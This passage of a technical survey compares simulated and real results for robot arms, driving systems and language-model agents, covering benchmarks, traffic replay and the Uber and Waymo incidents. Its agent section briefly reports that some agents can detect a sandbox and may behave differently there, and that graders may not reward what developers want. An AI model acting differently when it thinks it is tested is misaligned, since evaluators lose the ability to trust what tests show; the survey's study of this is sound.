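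| Kind of change | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.540 |
| Layout | 0.679 | 0.644 | 1.000 | 0.670 |
| Wording | 0.241 | 0.473 | 0.031 | 0.340 |
| Unseen objects | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.297 | Not tested |

On the real robot, unseen objects lowered every policy's performance the most, as REALM predicted. In VLA-Arena, new layouts lowered every policy's performance the most, so developers who relied on it would have worked on the wrong problem first. Developers who relied on SIMPLER would have had no warning about unseen objects, but they would have known what to check if it had come with the note "no unseen objects".

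Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of objects. The researchers used each simulator's own set of unseen objects, and VLA-Arena's may have been easier to handle. The real results are also imprecise. The researchers ran only five real trials for each combination of policy, task and change, so each real success rate rests on about 45 trials. With that many trials, the measured success rates of two policies that both truly succeed half the time would differ by more than 10 points in about a third of comparisons.

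In one REALM task, the researchers replaced a banana with five other objects in turn, including a carrot and a hot dog. The policies' success rates changed, but their ranking stayed the same.

In the other experiment, the researchers gave the policies some further training in REALM before testing them there. A policy trained on real camera images may do badly in a simulator partly because the simulated images differ from its training images. The further training raised the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, even though some policies got worse at some tasks. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the sensitivities matched reality less well than with no further training, probably because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks. The researchers needed real trials to find the best number of demonstrations, so a developer without any would not know how many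 to use.

### SO-101 Bench: the right order and the wrong rates

Most robot studies put policies trained on real data into a simulator. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, instead ran policies trained in simulation on a real arm, which is closer to the situation the forecasting argument describes. The SO-101 is a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120–150. Hickok built a digital twin of one and fine-tuned four vision-language-action models on demonstrations people gave by steering the simulated arm. In a fifth policy, OpenAI's language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote code to control the arm, and one of the four fine-tuned models, Galaxea 0.5, did the grasping. None of the five had used real data from this setup.

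Hickok then ran all five in the twin and on the real arm, with 45 matching arrangements of objects. The tasks included putting objects in a bin and placing one object between two others.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 points |
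| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 points |

The simulated ranking was exactly right. It could easily have been slightly wrong, since π0.5 beat MolmoAct2 on the real arm by a single success, 8 to 7. Hickok's 95% confidence interval for the MMRV runs from 0 to 0.169.

Developers couldn't have corrected the success rates by subtracting a fixed amount. If they had measured the gap for MolmoAct2 and applied it to GR00T N1.7, they would have predicted a 47% success rate, but the actual rate was 24%.

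Hickok traces many of the failures to the real plastic bin being far lighter than the simulated one. An attempt counted as a failure if the bin moved more than half an inch. In the single-object bin task, GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 9 of 9 simulated attempts but only 3 of 9 real ones. The policy that used GPT-6.1 Sol failed 16 times on the real arm, knocking the bin in 5 of those attempts. If those 5 had succeeded, its real success rate would have been 76%, still 9 points below its simulated rate. Hickok also notes that many of the larger objects were only 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size in the simulator, which could account for some of the remaining gap.

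If someone had noted beforehand that the simulated bin was too heavy, a reader could have named the failure and predicted that the simulator would overestimate performance on the bin tasks. It would have been much harder to predict how much performance would drop, because that depends on how often and how hard each policy bumps the bin.

In a separate experiment, Hickok compared two copies of an older model, GR00T N1.6. One learned from real demonstrations and ran on the real arm, while the other learned from simulated demonstrations and ran in the twin. Their success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 across 15 combinations of task and object type. They also failed in similar ways. With familiar objects, most failures were inaccurate placements (69% on the real arm and 62% in the twin). With unfamiliar types of object, most were failed grasps or choices of the wrong object (74% on the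 real arm and 93% in the twin).

Predicting individual attempts was harder. The two copies had the same outcome in 66% of paired attempts. With overall success rates of 61% and 45%, their outcomes would have matched 49% of the time by chance. The starting positions were not identical, and the simulated copy had half as much training data, so the simulator did not cause all of the disagreement.

### X2Real: when a mistake can't be undone

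A developer may want to know which tasks a single policy will fail at, rather than which policy is best. *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), by the company X Square Robot, addresses this question. The company's engineers adjusted the simulated arm's controls until it followed recorded movements to within millimetres of the real arm. They also copied the lighting and objects of a real test booth by hand. They then compared the simulated and real results of one policy, trained only on real data, on eight tasks.

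For five general tasks, such as putting a spoon in a bowl or pressing buttons in order, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96. It fell to 0.74 when the engineers included three precision tasks: putting a pair of glasses on a shelf, sliding a ring onto a rod and stacking three cups. The correlation for partial-progress scores fell less, from 0.99 to 0.84.

Recordings of the robot suggest why. In the spoon task, the real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one needed about ten tries. The success rates were still similar, 100% and 80%, because a failed grasp did no harm. In the glasses task, a failed placement could fold the legs of the glasses, and the policy had never learned to handle folded glasses. It succeeded in 70% of real trials and none of the simulated ones.

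The same inaccuracy in the simulator can therefore delay a robot by a few seconds in one task and make the whole attempt fail in another. This matches the theory behind the simulation lemma, in which the worst case is an error the agent can never recover from. Developers can often tell in advance which tasks allow a second try, and they could trust simulated success rates least for the tasks that don't.

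X2Real also shows that simulators can underestimate real success. Hickok recommends treating simulated success rates as an upper bound, but on the glasses task the real success rate was 70 points higher than the simulated one. One likely reason is that policies do better in the environment where they trained. Hickok's policies learned their tasks in the simulator, while X Square Robot's learned from real demonstrations. Ranawaka and colleagues reported results that fit this explanation. They fine-tuned three policies on real demonstrations of three tasks, and in eight of the nine cases simulated success was lower than real success. In the ninth, both were zero. For a policy trained in simulation, the simulator is more likely to overestimate real success than to underestimate it.

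### Why some studies find high agreement

Ranawaka and colleagues report some of the best agreement so far between simulated and real results. Their system, SimFoundry, builds a simulated scene from a video of the real one. Across seven tasks and five policies, the mean Pearson correlation was 0.911 and the mean MMRV was 0.018. When they tested the same policies in PolaRiS, another system that copies real scenes, the mean correlation was more than 0.59 lower. PolaRiS does better if the policies are first trained in it, but Ranawaka and colleagues did not train them in either system.

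The match between simulated and real success rates varied much more across tasks than the correlations did. In Marker in Cup, the simulated rates were within 8 percentage points of the real ones for all five policies. In Stack Dishware, π0 succeeded in every real trial but only 34% of simulated ones, although the correlation for that task was 0.883. A developer who trusted SimFoundry's success rates because they were accurate on the first task would have greatly underestimated π0 on the second.

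Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces*, found even higher agreement without copying any test scene. They ran policies in a large collection of simulated homes and other buildings and compared the results with 752 real trials from RoboArena, a project in which many laboratories test the same policies. For picking up objects, the Pearson correlation was 0.96 and the rank correlation 0.98. For opening and closing things, they had fewer real trials, and the correlations were positive but more uncertain.

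Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic. They write in *AnyRank* that existing simulators and video world models (neural networks that predict what a robot's cameras will see) predict real performance only weakly when the real tests cover large and diverse sets of starting conditions. They also used RoboArena data, but with a video world model instead of a physics simulator, and they did not restrict the tests to picking. For six of the seven policies, the correlation between predicted and real performance was 0.05. Using another set of real tests, from the Toyota Research Institute, they compared three policies' real results with their results in a physics simulator. Across six comparisons, the correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.997.

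Much of the difference between these studies may come from how far apart the policies are in skill. Badithela and colleagues left the seventh RoboArena policy out of the figure of 0.05 because it was far worse than the others. With it included, the correlation was high. An invented example shows how strong this effect can be:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 40% |
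| B | 43% | 42% |
| C | 41% | 44% |
| D | 5% | 5% |

The simulator ranks the three good policies in reverse order, but the Pearson correlation is still 0.98. The MMRV is only 0.025, because the good policies perform so similarly that misordering them adds little to it. Only the rank correlation, 0.2, shows the misordering. Such a simulator is good enough to reject D but useless for choosing among the other three.

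The policies in SimFoundry often had very different real success rates, which ranged from 0% to 72% in the fruit-serving task. The six RoboArena policies were closely matched, with average scores between 0.35 and 0.46. Even with all the available RoboArena data, Badithela and colleagues couldn't separate the top four with 90% confidence. A simulator can't be expected to reproduce an order that is still uncertain after thousands of real trials.

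Narrow tests also help. SimFoundry copies the scene of the real trials, and the strongest result in MolmoSpaces concerns a single skill, so both simulators were checked close to the conditions of use. Simulators can be less reliable further from those conditions. Hickok points out that SIMPLER ranked policies well in its original tests but had the lowest average rank correlation in the June comparison, which used new policies and new real trials.

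### Explanations afterwards and predictions beforehand

Several of these studies link a simplification to a failure, but in most of them the researchers made the link after seeing the failure. Hickok's explanation of the bin failures is convincing because it fits the rule about moving the bin and the recorded collisions. A stronger test would be to make the simulated bin lighter and see whether the gap closes. Kadian and colleagues ran a similar test when they switched off wall sliding. X Square Robot's engineers are less specific, suggesting that the simulator, the controller or the rendering could have caused the extra failed grasps.

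It is also easier to explain a failure afterwards than to predict it. Once the arm has knocked over a light bin, the bin's mass stands out among the things the simulator got wrong. Before the trials, a forecaster would also have had to consider errors in the friction of the table, the shapes of 138 objects and the flexibility of the plastic arm, and most of these might have turned out not to matter.

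In the June comparison, researchers connected a simplification in a test to a possible misleading result in advance. REALM's original layout test moved the surrounding objects but not the object the robot had to handle. The researchers reasoned that a policy could pass by repeating a memorised movement, so they moved the target object as well. This change guards against passing a policy that relies on memory, but it doesn't show how many policies would have passed the original test that way.

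Kim and colleagues' simulated tests give more specific predictions that others could check on hardware. When they blocked the robot's wrist camera, π0.5's success rate at picking up objects fell to 2%. Blocking the other camera reduced it to 20%, while changing the brightness of the lights had little effect. A developer could therefore predict that dirt on the wrist camera will disable this policy and that a dim room probably won't.

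The wording of the instruction also affected the gap between two policies, π0 and π0.5. π0 came within 1 point of π0.5 with wordings that were common in the policies' training data, but was 14 points behind with others. A simulator that always gives the same instruction could therefore make one policy look much better than another because of a wording choice that its developers barely noticed.

AnyRank uses a simulated ranking of policies to forecast their real ranking. The developer must enter the predicted scores before the first real trial and can't change them later. The method uses these scores to divide its allowance for error among the pairs of policies, which affects which policy to test next. It can stop at any time and leaves policies tied if the evidence can't separate them. If the trials are independent and come from the same mix of conditions, the chance of any wrong ranking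 stays below a limit the developer sets, even if the simulator was completely wrong.

Badithela and colleagues directly measured the benefit of a good forecast in one case, and it was small. A video world model predicted how well policies would fold a real towel, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the policies' actual performance. Using these predictions reduced the number of real trials the method needed to rank all the policies from 204 to 195.

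## Evidence from automated driving

The robot arms in these experiments mostly handle objects that stay put until something moves them. People on the road respond to what a car does, so a driving simulator also has to predict their behavior. Errors in those predictions can change which driving policy looks best and which driver appears to have caused a crash.

### Four common simplifications

Many simulators use *log replay*, in which the other vehicles repeat movements recorded on a real drive, whatever the simulated car does.

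Rule-based drivers usually use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a vehicle's acceleration from its own speed and the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. They can brake for the simulated car, but they follow the centre of their lane and don't swerve or wave anyone through.

*Simplified sensor data.* Some simulators render artificial camera images. Others give the policy the exact positions of everything nearby.

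*Missing rare events.* A replayed drive contains only what happened on that day, and most days have no ambulances or power cuts.

Developers often document such choices. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the widely used nuPlan simulator, says that vehicles can be replayed or rule-based, but pedestrians and cyclists never react because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". Readers can tell from this that nuPlan is unreliable for predicting what happens when a car fails to slow for someone stepping off the kerb.

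### How replayed traffic creates false collisions and hides mistakes

Suppose a human driver passed a parked van at 8 metres per second with another car 10 metres behind. A simulator replays the scene with a policy driving the human's car, but the policy stops for the van.

1. The policy brakes at 4 metres per second squared and stops after 2 seconds, having travelled 8 metres.
2. The car behind keeps going at 8 metres per second, because in the recording nobody braked in front of it.
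3. A quarter of a second after the policy's car stops, the other car hits it.

A real driver would probably have braked, so this collision is false. Replay can also hide a real mistake:

1. In the recording, a human driver edges towards the next lane, and someone there slows down to make room.
2. In the replay, the gap opens at the same moment, even if the policy has done nothing to ask for it.
3. The policy moves into the gap and gets a good score.
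4. On the road, nobody makes room, and the car gets stuck or forces its way in.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *AETHER*. They ran four driving policies in reconstructed real scenes, once with replayed vehicles and once with vehicles that brake when something blocks their way. They blamed the policy for a collision unless its car was stationary or a faster vehicle had hit it from behind.

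| Episodes with a collision, out of 656 | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Not the policy's fault | 195 | 9 |
| The policy's fault | 113 | 139 |

Nearly all the blameless collisions under replay were rear-end crashes. Only 6% followed braking harder than 4 metres per second squared, so braking much gentler than an emergency stop was usually enough to cause one. The evidence that replay hides mistakes is weaker. Li and colleagues write in their summary that replay under-counts the collisions a policy causes, but the rise from 113 to 139 could be due to chance, since their 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 10.

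Someone who knew only that the traffic was replayed could have predicted the false rear-end crashes. It is harder to predict whether replay would make the policies' own mistakes look more or less common, because a replayed car may fail to avoid a bad manoeuvre or may happen to leave room for it.

With reactive traffic, developers no longer assume that nobody reacts, but they must assume how people react. In *Apollo World* (2026), reactive vehicles raised the share of ordinary scenes without a collision from 92.3% to 98.9%. In a set of scenes with dense traffic, however, the tested car's collision rate was 2.1% when the other drivers were at their most cautious and 15.6% when they were at their most aggressive, so changing that one setting could make the same policy look about seven times safer.

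### Which planner looks best

The *planner* is the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path. Scores out of 100 on one set of nuPlan scenes, from *MDG* (2025) and *CaRL* (2025), show how much planners can depend on replayed traffic.

| Planner | How it works | Replayed traffic | Rule-based traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |
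| Diffusion Planner | Imitates human driving | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| IDM | Hand-written rules | 75.6 | 77.3 |

Diffusion Planner loses 7 points, while the others barely change. *CaRL*'s explanation is that imitation planners learned from traffic that did not react and have difficulty adapting to traffic that does. If that is right, these planners rely on a documented simplification.

But the rule-based drivers may be partly to blame. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced them with a neural network that had learned from recorded traffic. On a set of difficult scenes, the order of the planners changed:

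| Planner | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid (mostly rules) | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Recorded human drive | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The human's own drive scored lower than PDM-Closed in rule-based traffic but higher than every planner in learned traffic. The lower score in rule-based traffic suggests that the rule-based vehicles often got in the way of a path that had been safe in reality. On randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed ranked first with both kinds of traffic, so the reversal is limited to difficult scenes.

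None of these planners drove on a road, so the experiment doesn't show which order is right. The learned traffic and the imitation planners both copy recorded human driving, so they may be unusually compatible.

Learned traffic models also have errors. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compares simulated vehicles with recorded ones and finds that those in a leading simulator, World Engine, start to react at about the right time but react about twice as hard as the recorded ones. In *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), learned traffic models avoided many of the collisions that replay produced, but they collided more often when the tested car left its recorded path, which it never did in the recordings they had learned from.

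Training on a mix of replayed and reactive traffic may work best. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares each type alone with an even mix of the two, and reports the most robust results with the mix.

### Rendered camera images

Many recent simulators build a three-dimensional copy of a recorded scene and render what the car's cameras would see from a new position. The images get worse as the car moves away from the path of the original drive. AlpaSim, one such simulator, therefore keeps the car within 4 metres of that path, according to *Argus* (2026).

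Li and colleagues set the limit by measuring how far the car could move sideways from its recorded path before object detection fell below 90% of its level on that path. They did this for two of the four planners, and the limit was 3 metres for UniAD and 2 metres for VAD. They applied UniAD's limit to the other two planners without measuring theirs. The area within the limit is a validation domain in the engineers' sense, and its boundary can differ between policies. In reactive traffic, 64% of the collisions that were the policies' fault happened inside this domain. The rest might have been caused by the planner's mistake or by a bad image.

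Even inside the boundary, the rendered images are worse than real ones. UniAD's detection score fell from 0.380 on real images to 0.265 on images rendered from the recorded path itself.

Poor rendered images can make a planner look worse than it is. Li and colleagues use a machine-learning program to clean up the images. VAD completed 42% of its route with the program and 10% without it. *RECAST* (2026) also reports different outcomes for the same planner when only the method of drawing the other vehicles changed.

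### Simulation compared with tracks and roads

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports an early comparison of simulated and track tests of a full-size car. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, and turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The researchers built a digital copy of a Californian test track and simulated 1,294 versions of this scene with different timings. In 2% of them, the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre, which the researchers counted as unsafe. They then repeated seven versions on the real track with a dummy pedestrian.

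| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 15 | 1 (6.7%) |

The simulator was good for choosing which cases to test on the track, which is valuable because eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half-day for about 25 runs. However, it predicted poorly how close the car would come. In one version, the smallest distance was 4.8 metres in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 metres in five track runs. In the one case that was wrongly cleared in simulation, the distance was 5.9 metres in simulation and 1.9 metres on the track.

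Fremont and colleagues list several possible reasons for the differences, including less dense laser-scanner data in the simulator, a slight slope that the simulator may have modelled badly, and staff having to start the dummy by hand. They did not remove these one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered. The unsafe runs seem to have come mostly from faults in Apollo. In four of the six, it kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going first.

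Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated the effects of simulated motion and simulated sensors. They used a small vehicle on indoor tracks and compared four arrangements:

- everything simulated
- a real vehicle that received simulated sensor data
- a real vehicle that received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added
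- everything real

The sensor data accounted for more of the difference in behaviour than the vehicle's motion did, and only the setup with virtual obstacles in real sensor data reproduced the real-world failures. So for this vehicle, a note about simulated images deserved a higher rank than a note about simulated steering. The order could differ for a heavy car at high speed, which travels farther during a delay in the brakes or steering.

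Comparisons of simulated and real driving on public roads are rare. As *DriveE2E* (2025) points out, traffic at a junction never repeats exactly, and controlling it could endanger other people. Luo, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA avoided this problem in *Sim2Val* (2025) by simulating drives that had already taken place. They paired 138 real drives through intersections and 75 around bends with reconstructions of the same scenes, using the same driving policy. The correlation between simulated and real values was above 0.9 for both the car's distance from the nearest vehicle and its average distance from the lane centre.

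They then used extra simulations to improve the real estimate:

estimate = real average + β × (average of extra simulations − average of paired simulations),

where β depends on how closely the simulated and real results vary together. If the simulator always makes distances 2 metres too long, the error cancels inside the brackets. The simulator therefore needs to be well correlated with reality but doesn't need to be accurate. For the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, 138 real drives and 781 extra simulations gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would have given.

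This method can produce a trustworthy number from a simulator with unknown simplifications, but it requires real drives with the policy being tested. Luo and colleagues also point out that it estimates averages and may miss rare dangerous events. Since the same policy drove both versions of each scene, the simulated car probably stayed close to the recorded path, where reconstructions are most accurate.

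### Self-play: learning to drive among copies of oneself

In *self-play*, a policy learns in traffic made up of copies of itself. The other vehicles react to it, and they become better drivers as the policy improves. The best-known example is Apple's GIGAFLOW (2025), which trained without recordings of human driving. In a long self-play test, its policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road), according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026).

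Later papers describe several of GIGAFLOW's simplifications:

- The maps are synthetic, and all road users have the same kind of dynamics (*TerraZero* (2026)).
- Cars, pedestrians and cyclists all move according to one "bicycle" model, a simplified set of equations for a steered vehicle, and receive their destinations in the same way (*SHRED* (2026)).
- The policy receives a list of objects and road lines instead of camera images, as did other self-play driving policies before *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026).

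A pedestrian who moves like a vehicle can't step sideways or turn on the spot, so a reader of this list could predict trouble near crossings. The effect of training with copies of the same policy is harder to see. If every car learns that the one on the left goes first at a narrow gap, they will never collide there, even though no human driver knows the rule. The test that produced the 3-million-kilometre figure also used copies, so it could not reveal this problem. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads.

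GIGAFLOW's developers used domain randomisation, but the 3 million kilometres can't be converted into an accident rate among human drivers without evidence of how people respond to the policy. Researchers who hope to deploy a self-play policy in Tartu, Estonia, tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW's results with other software and a modified training process, but their policies did not perform as well.

### Uber, 2018: pedestrians outside crossings

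On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. The board also found that the system was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. It concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone.

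The assumption about crossings was part of the software's design, not a simplification in a training environment, and the public learned of it only through the investigation. If someone had listed "pedestrians cross only at crossings" as an assumption beforehand, any reader could have predicted that real use would violate it, since people cross elsewhere every day. But to predict this crash, the reader would also have needed to know about the discarded movements and to doubt that the safety driver would step in.

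### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to do so. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports 19 violations recorded by schools in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025 and issued a recall in December. On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents the agency had counted happened after the fix. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

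The query is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. The count probably covers much more time after the fix than before, so it doesn't show that the fix had no effect.

NHTSA is still examining what caused the later incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so it is too early to attribute them to training, design or operation. A note such as "few stopped school buses in the training data" would have described the failure, but nothing reported so far shows that such a note existed or would have been true. Even after the problem was identified and recorded, Waymo seems to have been too optimistic in expecting the fix to solve it.

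### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for confirmation before they proceed. That day, they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer.

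A backlog of requests can build quickly. In an invented example, ten staff members each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. If 60 arrive every minute, 400 are waiting after ten minutes, and the next car to join the queue waits 20 minutes.

The rule about asking for confirmation dated from Waymo's early deployment, when it had fewer cars, and the company says the rule worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo's operations assumed that only a few cars would need help at once, and that assumption failed. Waymo knew the rule beforehand but described its limits publicly only after the event. Someone who knew the rule, the number of cars and the number of staff could have predicted a backlog in a city-wide power cut and roughly estimated its size.

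A list of training simplifications would probably not have helped, since most of the cars' crossings succeeded. A more realistic simulator that tests one car at a time probably would not have helped either, because the backlog arises only when many cars share staff. A comment published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society describes a related problem in which some of the stranded taxis were blocking others. Clearing the streets could therefore require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

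## Evidence from software agents

Language-model agents work with tools, customers and code. Their sandboxes usually rest on four assumptions: the tools work, the users cooperate, the grader rewards what the developers want, and the agent can't harm anything outside the task. By the end of 2026, researchers had evidence against all four. Some agents can also detect that they are in a sandbox and may behave differently as a result.

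### Tools that always work

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 models' accuracy on 199 short tasks from existing tests with their accuracy on the same tasks disturbed in 22 ways. Each disturbance is based on a documented fault in real agent software or on a published study. For example, one widely used software library waits forever by default if a tool doesn't reply.

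| What changed | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The text the agent reads | Typing errors in the request | Under 5 points |
| The choice of tools | A second tool with the same name | 10–20 points |
| The result of the first tool call | A time-out | About 30 points |
| Labels that suggest cost or speed | A wrong tool whose name ends in "Fast" | About 40 points |

Most models got between 60% and 75% of the undisturbed tasks right, so a 40-point loss means failing more than half of the tasks they could otherwise do. With misleading labels, the most common mistake was to pick a tool whose name suggested efficiency, even though its description listed a higher cost. Developers could have listed all these simplifications in advance, but they could not have learned from the list that misleading labels do a great deal of damage and typing errors almost none.

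In the tool-error tests, a program intercepted the agent's first call, returned an error and gave the agent another turn. Every task included such an error, so the 30-point loss applies to tasks with an error. The overall loss in deployment also depends on how often the tools fail, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

Three of the models appear in two versions, before and after reinforcement learning on undisturbed examples. Subtracting the published losses from the published accuracies shows what this training changed:

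| Model | Normal accuracy, before and after training | Accuracy after a tool error, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.3%, 70.4% | 36.8%, 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.8%, 63.8% | 37.1%, 32.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8%, 62.8% | 34.4%, 33.2% |

All three models improved at the undisturbed tasks, but none improved at recovering from an error. Their reliance on working tools grew by 8 to 17 points, although the smallest increase is within the margin of error. Imitation had a much worse effect. A model the same size as the second, trained to copy undisturbed examples, got 60% of normal tasks right but only 2% after a tool error.

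Zhou and colleagues also tried domain randomisation, training a copy of Qwen2.5-3B on disturbed requests, tools and labels but never on tool errors. Tool errors lowered this copy's accuracy by 23.1 points, 27% less than the 31.5-point drop for the copy trained on undisturbed examples. The original model had dropped 23.7 points, so randomised training mostly avoided the reliance that ordinary training added. The randomised copy also had the highest accuracy of the three after an error, at 41%.

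The improvement came from the model trying again more often after tool errors. In 1,194 trials with such errors, the number of times it gave up without making another call fell from 380 to 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to 462. This is more encouraging than the braking example, in which varying the deceleration couldn't prepare a policy for a missing delay, because a habit of retrying can help with faults that nobody listed. But although the benchmark gives full credit for repeating the right call, a refund agent that repeats a payment after a time-out may pay the customer twice.

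Most of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Twenty are open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The other, OpenAI's o4-mini, dates from 2025 and lost 28 points to tool errors and 33 to misleading labels. Size alone didn't solve the problem, since the 32-billion-parameter version of LoopTool lost 40 points to tool errors and the 8-billion-parameter version lost 30. It is still unclear how the strongest current models would do or how errors build up over a long task.

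Changing the language of the request does far more damage than typing errors. The tests cited by Liu and colleagues, in which GPT-5 made twice as many mistakes with Chinese instructions as with English ones, also covered four other models and two other languages. These were the error rates on tool calls:

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |
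| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |

Someone who knew only that a sandbox contained nothing but English requests could have predicted the direction of every change in the table. The rankings are less predictable. GPT-5 was fourth of the five in English and first in Chinese, and the rank correlation between those two columns is only 0.2. Every model also made fewer mistakes in Igbo than in Chinese or Hindi, even though Igbo is much rarer online. One possible reason is that many mistakes came from filling in a tool's fields in the user's language, and a model that knows little Igbo may be less inclined to write in it. These models, too, date from 2024 and 2025.

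### Customers who always cooperate

In many sandboxes for customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind AgentRobustBench, compared these simulated customers with people playing the same role. They used τ-bench, which tests agents on airline bookings and shop orders. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent (GPT-5.2), the tasks and the grader stayed the same, so the difference in the agent's success shows how much that success depends on the customer being simulated.

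To compare behaviour, the researchers measured how often people and simulators did various things. If people do something at rate h and a simulator does it at rate m, the similarity score is

100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h),

which is 100 when the rates match. Applied to some of the published figures for GPT-4o as the customer, the formula gives:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
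|---|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

Their overall index averages six scores out of 100. Four cover the customer's behaviour: style, how they give information, how they ask for or give clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. The fifth compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, and the sixth compares the ratings that each kind of customer gave the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. When the researchers compared separate groups of people with one another, the score was 92.7.

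The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, and the most favourable one overestimated it by 14 points, at 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the overestimates to how helpful the simulators are. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real one only asks for help with a return. Simulators also rarely express anger when the agent makes a mistake.

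Readers could have predicted this overestimate from a note such as "simulated customers are cooperative." A note that "a language model plays the customer" would not have been enough, because the agent did worse with four models that other researchers had specially trained to imitate people than with real people. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because these models were bad at following the instructions for their role.

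An agent's measured success rate can be fairly accurate even when the simulated customer sounds unnatural. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for style, against 45.1 for DeepSeek-V3.1, but the agent's results with GPT-4o were at least as close to its results with people as its results with DeepSeek-V3.1 were. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the difference in success rates across the levels, weighted by the number of tasks in each. The average difference from the results with people was 0.096 for GPT-4o and 0.119 for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with 0.081 between groups of people.

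A simulated customer can be hard to fix even when its flaws are known. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers wrote their findings into the instructions for GPT-5-mini. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average difference in success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

The human customers were mostly English speakers in the United States. They were also role-playing, so testing a service agent with them ranks one tier below testing it with live customers.

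### Graders that capture the goal

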